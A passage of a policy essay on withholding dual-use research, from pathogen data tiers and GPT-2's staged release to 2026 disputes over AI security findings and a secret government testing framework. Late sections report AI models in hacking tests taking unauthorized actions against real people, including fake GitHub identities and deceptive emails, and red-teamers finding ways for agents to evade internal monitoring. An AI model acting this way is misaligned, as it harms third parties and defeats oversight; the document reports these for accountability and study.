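Some researchers want to control an earlier step, the data that biological AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels. The lowest level would hold the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would hold data from which a model could learn how to make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, worries more about models built for biological research than about ordinary chatbots, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

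At the upper levels, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system that held the data. They could take away results that passed a check, but not the data. This differs from classification in several ways:

| | Ordinary classification | Proposed data levels |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information the government owns or controls | New pathogen data from any laboratory |
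| Who gets access | People with a clearance and a need to know | Researchers who pass checks, which are stricter at higher levels |
| Who sets the rules | Mostly the president | An independent board, under a law passed by Congress |
| Appeals | Often years of waiting | A neutral body, with guaranteed deadlines for access decisions |
| Early release | When officials choose | Expected during a serious outbreak |

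The deadlines and appeals respond to a known problem. NIH committees already control access to some human genetic data to protect privacy, and scientists have complained that the committees take months, give obscure reasons and make decisions that are almost impossible to appeal. Tiered access can also make data more available. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) proposed a federal system partly because so much American biological data now sits in separate collections that do not work together.

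Some evidence suggests that withholding data weakens a model. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left out certain data on viruses, and both models did worse on virus-related tests. But when Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on some data of the kind left out, it improved at those tasks. This shows that the data matter, but also that leaving them out gives little lasting protection if anyone can download them and train the model on them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests in which ESM3 could still reproduce known hazardous proteins despite the omission.

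Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict only new data, before it becomes public. This avoids a hopeless attempt to recall data already online, but it assumes that future models will need the new data. If the same information can be derived from public genetic sequences, the levels will have to change. The secure systems have a good record in health research, where England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyze patient records without taking copies. Nobody has yet shown that these systems can support training large AI models or prevent biological misuse.

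Restrictions could also do serious harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from a University of Virginia researcher, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine designers were using early data before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposed levels, much of the research on how the virus infected cells might have started out restricted. An expert panel could have lifted the restrictions, but it would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. A safer rule would lift them automatically once doctors reported a cluster of human cases, and the panel would have to argue for restoring them.

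## Rules proposed for withholding AI research

AI researchers have a strong tradition of publishing their papers, programs and trained models for anyone to use. OpenAI broke with that tradition in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. Researchers have argued since then about what the field should withhold. Some proposed rules are meant to keep dangerous results from criminals, and others to keep valuable methods from rival states.

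### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

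Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions one at a time so that people could look for problems in each before the next came out. It called this "staged release". A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some outside researchers could reproduce the full model |
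| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Outside partners used the time to test the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles the model wrote credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better ones for the test, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideology.

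OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company thought a useful detector would have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If a website received a million comments written by people, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of them would flag 50,000, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

The last few months of withholding protected very little, because other groups caught up before the nine months were over. By August the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* in November, others had released larger models. OpenAI said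 it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, called it an irresponsible publicity stunt, and pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results. EFF, the digital rights group that had built a machine to break the DES cipher, objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also staged the release of a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted it needed so much fanfare. The publicity may itself have done some harm, because anyone interested in automated propaganda could learn from it which kind of model to build.

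The absence of known misuse of GPT-2 during its delayed release is hard to interpret. The delay might have prevented misuse, the model might have been too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI might have failed to notice misuse that did occur. The company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. But the full model doesn't seem to have caused much harm after its release in November 2019 either, which suggests that its weakness mattered more than the delay.

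By 2024 anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), and far stronger models are now public. This makes OpenAI's caution in 2019 look excessive, but the company was also worried about where the technology was heading. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, later compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. He also warned that "policy is a ratchet", as quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, because governments rarely give up a power once they have it. OpenAI's nine-month delay was easy to end because it was voluntary.

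Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it released the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose instead, partly because testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The term has also become vaguer since 2019, as the forum post *Staged release* complains. OpenAI released weaker versions of GPT-2 first. The June 2026 executive order instead encourages giving selected users early access to the finished model, which helps defenders prepare but does not let the public test a safer version first.

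### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly in response to the argument over GPT-2. They wanted a way to judge whether publishing a result would cause more misuse than it prevented. Their model leaves out accidents and the wider benefits of open science, so a publication that fails their test may still be worthwhile.

The first factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's model is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. If they would, publishing does little extra harm. Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing, because everyone can use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to write a shared rule, but it can mislead a laboratory acting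 alone, because withholding its work protects almost nobody if its competitors publish next month anyway.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A publication may contain everything they need, or they may still need money, equipment and skill. Those who gain most have enough skill to apply the result but not enough to discover it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Defensive research can help attackers too, for example by letting them practice evading a published detector.

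Publication helps defenders most if they did not already know about the danger and if it leads many more people to work on a solution. But an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk quickly and cheaply.

Software flaws do well on nearly all these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits software flaws, and both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from it. OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and one of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month.

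Other fields have no equivalent of a patch. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found a weakness in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for enriching uranium helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

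Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often resembles these cases because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Their example is a real fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Suppose that a university laboratory now invents a method that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording:

| Question | Flaw in a web browser | Voice-copying method |
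|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite likely | A few skilled groups might |
| Could they use the publication? | Yes, if it includes a working attack | Yes, if it includes a finished tool |
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually, a patch | No, since detectors make mistakes and people need to recognize voices |
| How fast would a fix spread? | In days or weeks, by automatic update | Slowly, as each company changes how it approves payments |

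The harm from publishing the method can depend heavily on the form of publication, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups want to use the method. Only 20 could invent it, another 80 could build it from a detailed paper, and 600 more could use a finished tool. Each group that has the method steals $100,000 a year.

| What the laboratory publishes | Groups with the method | Thefts each year | Share of thefts that new defenses must stop to break even |
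|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | $2 million | None |
| A detailed paper | 100 | $10 million | 80% |
| The paper and a finished tool | 700 | $70 million | 97% |

Publishing the tool looks reckless in this example, but that result depends heavily on whether criminals share their tools. If one of the 20 inventive groups sold its own tool to 400 others, thefts would reach $42 million even if the laboratory published nothing. In that case, publishing the laboratory's tool would leave the total stolen unchanged if the resulting defenses stopped 40 percent of thefts.

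The laboratory also has a better option than any in the table, which is to tell banks and companies that voices are now easy to copy and advise them to call back on a known number before paying anyone. This would give defenders most of what they need while helping criminals very little. Some people would doubt the warning, as they doubted OpenAI's, so the laboratory could let an independent expert test the voice-copying method and confirm that it works.

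Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws. They did not measure this or specify how much weight each factor in their model deserves. AI research also varies widely. When AI finds flaws in software, as Claude Mythos Preview does, the usual practice for handling such flaws still fits fairly well, because a patch can fix them.

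People who agree about the factors may still disagree about whether to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace many of these disputes to different beliefs about how likely misuse is, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They note that a laboratory can vary what it releases, when and to whom, but warn that it could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable advances to itself. They therefore want established institutions to govern these decisions, as in biology and computer security.

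### Secrecy among AI safety researchers

Some researchers who study the dangers of AI adopted much stricter rules for their own ideas. They mainly feared that an insight into how AI works would help others build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced a policy of nondisclosure by default. It would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them.

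In 2022, the AI company Conjecture published a policy with several levels of secrecy. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that the policy did not explain what kinds of technology belonged at each level. It left that decision to an "appointed infohazard coordinator" and proposed no consequences for the coordinator's mistakes. An American classification guide with the same faults would fail an inspection. Kembery gives Conjecture some credit, however, because he knew of no other company that had published such a policy.

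Informal norms have spread more widely than written policies. A researcher who believes an idea is dangerous may refuse to discuss it or share it only with trusted friends. Some AI safety researchers who have worked under these norms now think the norms usually do more harm than good.

Critics of the withholding norm mainly object that a secret idea gets no useful criticism. Most clever ideas about AI fail when someone tries them, and experts often cannot tell in advance which will work. But testing a dangerous idea means doing the work that the norm discourages, so its author may never find out that it was worthless. Authors also have little reason to search the literature for an idea they don't intend to use. Critics describe hearing supposedly dangerous secrets that turned out to be public ideas, several years old, that had produced mixed results.

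Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep it. A researcher who claims to know something too dangerous to share appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise. Inside an organization, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Leaders can defend a bad decision by citing reasons they cannot reveal, and can use secrecy rules to isolate or threaten employees who complain.

Government officials overclassify mainly to avoid punishment for a leak, while a researcher may gain admiration for claiming to have a secret. Neither is likely to suffer for keeping too much secret. But the government's rules at least require a marked document, an expiry date and a way to appeal, even if all three often work badly. A researcher who keeps an idea private may leave no record that anyone could review later.

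The critics would accept secrecy for an idea that greatly improves AI, that someone has shown to work on large systems, that the field does not already know, and that is of no particular use for safety. This would be a sensible test for a company with the means to run experiments. It works less well for a researcher with an untested idea, who would have to do a good deal of dangerous work to show that the idea meets the test.

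A reasonable defense of the norms is that publication is irreversible, while keeping a worthless idea secret does little harm. Secrecy does more harm when researchers hide ideas that would have helped with safety, or when several of them waste months on the same dead end.

Promises of secrecy can even lead people to share more. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* discusses information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely. It argues that researchers should keep such information secret even when they think the danger is imaginary. Otherwise, people with different views about AI risk will stop talking to one another, or the few really dangerous ideas will leak along with the harmless ones. It makes an exception for anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently.

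One reader suggested refining the rule so that the promise lasts only as long as the listener would have needed to make the discovery alone, such as a week. Government classification rarely ties secrecy to the likely time until rediscovery. The refinement is hard to apply because people can't easily judge what they would have discovered without a hint.

### Locking down the laboratories

Other proposals are meant to stop rival governments from copying algorithmic insights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series. He wrote that thousands of people at American AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He also wrote that employees talked about their work at parties and that outsiders could look through office windows. According to an indictment he cites,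 a Google engineer took AI code by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDF files.

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and the technical breakthroughs needed to build much more powerful systems. He thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet them, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. As a first step, he proposed that companies copy the practices of secretive trading firms, whose employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but seldom do.

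He wanted the government to eventually help run something closer to a weapons program. Researchers would need security clearances and work in secure rooms, with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep testing security by trying to break in.

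He predicted that without better security the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but it is hard to say whether he was right. The Chinese company DeepSeek has produced models that rival leading American ones on several tests. It could have done so through its own inventions, published research, study of how American models behave, or theft, and the models' performance alone doesn't show which.

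The physicists' silence about graphite probably made little difference to the German bomb project, so his historical example is weaker than it looks. Trading firms are better evidence that a company can keep a short, valuable secret. But outsiders need to check whether AI research is safe, and they have no such need with a trading firm's strategy.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, is the most detailed recent study of how to protect such insights. It draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight. The study covers methods used to train a model, improve it afterward, or run it more cheaply or effectively. It excludes weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public.

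Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but an insight may exist in code, emails, slides and many people's heads, and some of the most valuable take only a few sentences to explain. The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in conversation or at a conference. The report sets out five levels of protection, each building on the one before:

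| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Sensitive work shared only with teams that need it, and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Secrecy labels, separate compartments and a ban on personal devices |
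| 4 | A leading intelligence agency with up to $10 million | Review of publications and social media, limits on foreign travel, and reporting of relationships |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state, with up to $1 billion | No remote work, government-style vetting and living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an insight from a given attacker. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they leave companies to decide which insights to keep secret. The first two levels of protection are ordinary good practice. The third begins to hinder research, and the fourth and fifth would probably change how the whole organization works. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were effective and burdensome, but they disagreed about when the protection justified the burden.

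### How long a lead would last

Security can stop a rival from stealing an insight but not from discovering it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. An insight tends to stay exclusive longer if outsiders cannot infer it from a product's behavior and if few rivals are working on the same problem. It can also lose its value before anyone rediscovers it if a better method replaces it.

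Withholding a method may delay competitors by only a few months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It didn't publish the details of how o1 was trained. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published its own method and a model with similar abilities. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but the release of o1 showed every competitor that the approach worked. This is only one case, and nobody seems to have systematically measured how long AI companies' secrets last.

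An estimate of general progress gives a rough idea of what a delay is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A company that keeps all its improvements to itself for *L* months therefore has an advantage equivalent to multiplying its computing power by 2^(*L*/8):

| Months that rivals are behind | Equivalent advantage in computing power |
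|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 2 times |
| 24 | 8 times |
| 27 | About 10 times |
| 53 | About 100 times |

Aschenbrenner thought that protecting algorithmic secrets could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. On this trend, rivals would have to stay behind for more than two years for a tenfold advantage, and more than four for a hundredfold one. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and believed that a few breakthroughs would matter far more than the average improvement. If he is right, the table understates the value of secrecy. But if a four-month lead is typical, secrecy is worth much less than he claimed. The trend is also uncertain, as Kembery cites a range of 5 to 13 months for each halving.

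Secrecy also slows the company that practices it. Aschenbrenner accepted that it might slow a laboratory by 10 percent, but argued that keeping 90 percent of the progress as a national lead was better than having all of it stolen. A simple calculation supports him if secrecy delays rivals long enough. Suppose a laboratory working at full speed stays three months ahead because rivals get each insight after three months. If security slows its work by 10 percent but keeps insights exclusive for six months, its lead grows to 5.4 months of normal progress. If rivals would rediscover everything within three months anyway, its lead shrinks to 2.7 months.

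If security measures slow research by 10 percent, they only have to keep insights exclusive for about ten days longer to make up for it, which seems quite achievable. The strictest measures might slow research much more. If they halved its speed, they would have to keep each insight secret for twice as long just to preserve the same lead.

A stolen insight is also worth little to a rival that lacks the chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. Strict secrecy therefore makes most sense against the few states and companies that could use it quickly.

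### What safety research would lose

Many methods make AI both more capable and safer, so a company can't always hide one kind of progress without hiding the other. One example in the RAND report is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Researchers published an early version in 2017. A rival that had obtained it earlier could have made all its later models more useful, but also better at following people's intentions. If one company had kept the method secret, other companies' models might have behaved worse for longer, and outside researchers would have had less chance to study the method's faults.

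Compartments would create problems inside the company too. A safety researcher may need to see the training method, the data and several teams' test results to find out why a model has learned to deceive its users. At the highest level of protection, nobody could have access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this would be particularly hard in AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from different areas.

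Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to hold companies to account. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets the public see what laboratories are working on. Under the fourth level of protection, a company would review its employees' publications and could block an embarrassing safety result of no use to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to be able to threaten leakers with prison. The threat would give employees even more reason to stay silent about a danger, unless the law clearly protected those who reported it to a regulator.

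Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy would help safety by preserving a lead. He argues that a country one or two years ahead has time to spend six months making a dangerous system safe, while a country one or two months ahead will feel it has to keep racing. This is the best safety argument for guarding algorithmic insights. But it works only if the leading company uses its lead to slow down, and nothing in his proposal would require that. Rivals that cannot see how far ahead the leader is may also race harder because they assume the worst.

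## AI safety findings withheld from the public in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government withheld evidence about what the most capable models can do. The companies usually let a few outsiders examine what they withheld, on terms the companies set. The government cut back its public reports and refused to publish its rules for testing models, and a nonprofit had to sue to find out more.

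### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than earlier models and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

The program adapts coordinated disclosure, which normally deals with one flaw at a time, to a model that could find flaws in thousands of companies' software. Nobody can report flaws that haven't been found yet, so Anthropic gave defenders access to the model to search their own code before attackers had anything as good.

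How long such a head start should last depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose the model can find 120 serious flaws in one company's software, and the company's engineers can repair 15 a week. A four-week head start would leave 60 flaws when attackers get a similar tool, and an eight-week head start would leave none. A six-month head start would protect this company no better than eight weeks, but everyone outside the program would have to wait longer for the tool. They benefit only indirectly, when they install updates from suppliers that had access.

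On June 9, after the public had waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Mondaq names alongside Mythos as a reason for President Trump's June order on AI security. GPT-5.5-Cyber may not have matched Mythos, but restricting models of that class for much longer would probably have provided less and less protection.

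Critics had called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 a publicity stunt, and Anthropic also stood to gain from advertising its Mythos model as too dangerous to sell. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

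Outsiders could therefore check the danger better than the benefit. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, not exploit them as attackers do, so a reviewer measuring the benefit would want to know how many new flaws the partners found, how many false alarms they investigated, and how much expert help the model needed. The partners have good reason to keep a flaw's details private until they have fixed it, but they could publish totals much sooner.

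### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used internal data from Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it is, models may improve faster than regulators and safety researchers expect.

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

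Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a competitor would benefit from a detailed account of which research tasks AI speeds up and how. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same argument. Publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details is sensible in principle, but here those details were also the main evidence for the conclusion.

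Readers can still check part of the estimate by testing each model Anthropic releases to see whether the pace of improvement has doubled. This check comes late, because a company has its newest models before the public does. It also reveals little about the cause, since more chips or more staff could speed up progress too. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can run short of chips, whereas AI that helps build better AI might keep accelerating the work. Readers have to rely on METR to identify the cause.

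METR gave them some reasons to do so. It disclosed that its best evidence was missing, so readers knew to be cautious. It also criticized its host, concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Investors can sue over false statements in such filings, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. But Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones, so the filing only partly confirms METR's estimate.

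### What outside evaluators may publish

Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for outside evaluators that autumn, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
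| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms look better for METR, since "confidential information" could cover almost anything a company has not published. However, Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish, while OpenAI has made agreements with four groups. Several evaluators are harder to mislead than one if their agreed scopes overlap enough for them to check one another.

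Limiting a company to narrow redactions may not achieve much, because it can remove very few words and still remove the ones that matter most. Three weeks after Anthropic announced its redaction terms, METR's assessment appeared without most of its best evidence. A second evaluator with access to the full text could say whether each deletion was justified without revealing what was deleted.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and the bank cannot send them away. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

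Even so, evaluators have published unflattering results. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described gaps, as of three months earlier, in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had tested the system for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major part of training. OpenAI said in October that it now monitored every such run for its most capable models. As with the disclosure of a software flaw, a delay of a few months gave the company time to make repairs without hiding the problem permanently.

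### The limits on CAISI's reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government, some of them before release, and has published reports on what they can do. In June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

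National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They acted amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The pause may also have been partly a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also describes earlier interference. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

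CAISI still published some assessments. On July 23 it and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in mid-June. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI's results "are no longer being published". The letter also cited the Kimi K3 assessment.

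Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are Chinese open-weight models, so any well-equipped laboratory can test them. Outsiders depend on CAISI much more for information about American models that companies have not yet released. The Kimi K3 assessment included some closed American models for comparison, tested with their safeguards switched off, so the public learned a little about them too. American companies may have insisted on confidentiality when they let CAISI test their models. But if the government publishes weaknesses only in a rival country's models, readers will reasonably wonder what it has found in American ones.

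Criticism came from both parties. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers and made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models. He also supported a role for the NSA and wanted CAISI to complement its expertise.

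The British institute has shown that a government tester can publish alarming results about American models. In the summer it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules, so readers did not have to rely on the institute alone. Other developers could learn from the mistake, and attackers could use little of what the institute published.

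### A testing framework the public has not seen

In his June order, Trump also told officials to write a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models during up to 30 days of early government access, and for choosing "trusted partners" who would also get the models early. The order classified the tests of hacking ability but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for which models are covered was also classified.

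Officials finished the framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that things being unclassified did not mean the administration was going to "broadcast them to everyone".

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On August 4, officials went over the finished framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained. The officials told the group that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, Semafor reported.

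People at the briefings soon described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review work. The next day, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models.

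The White House described the arrangement as voluntary and, in a statement quoted by PBS, denied that it was overseeing all new models. But according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office had given Anthropic 90 minutes on June 12 to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The memorandum adds that OpenAI agreed that month to limit its new models to partners vetted by the government. Companies that saw this happen may not treat a voluntary review as optional, and they have a strong interest in knowing the rules.

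### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse announced in July that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

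The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they showed little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had joined the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information reported that the government still declined to produce key documents.

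That refusal came on October 30, in a letter that the National Cyber Director's office wrote on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarizes the letter and the list of records attached to it:

| Record | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
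|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the messages. Trusted partners get early access to models that may be very good at hacking, so a list of these partners would show foreign spies whom to target. Officials also said they took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied. The government could still publish the number of partners, their industries and how officials choose them.

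The government's reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official spoke of the framework as if it were unclassified. Obama's classification order lets officials classify a document after someone requests it, but only document by document, and a senior official must take responsibility. If the framework was already classified in August, the company employees who read it should have had clearances. The government may have an explanation, but it has not given one publicly.

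Officials withheld the entire seven-page framework, and it is also hard to believe that all of it needed protection. Details of how to guard a model during testing may need to be secret. The definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the name of the official who decides do not obviously need to be, and reporters have already published much of this information.

Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government pointed to the draft order. There is a good reason to protect lawyers' discussion of the draft, since they need to be able to give a president frank advice. But the government could state which laws it relies on without releasing that advice.

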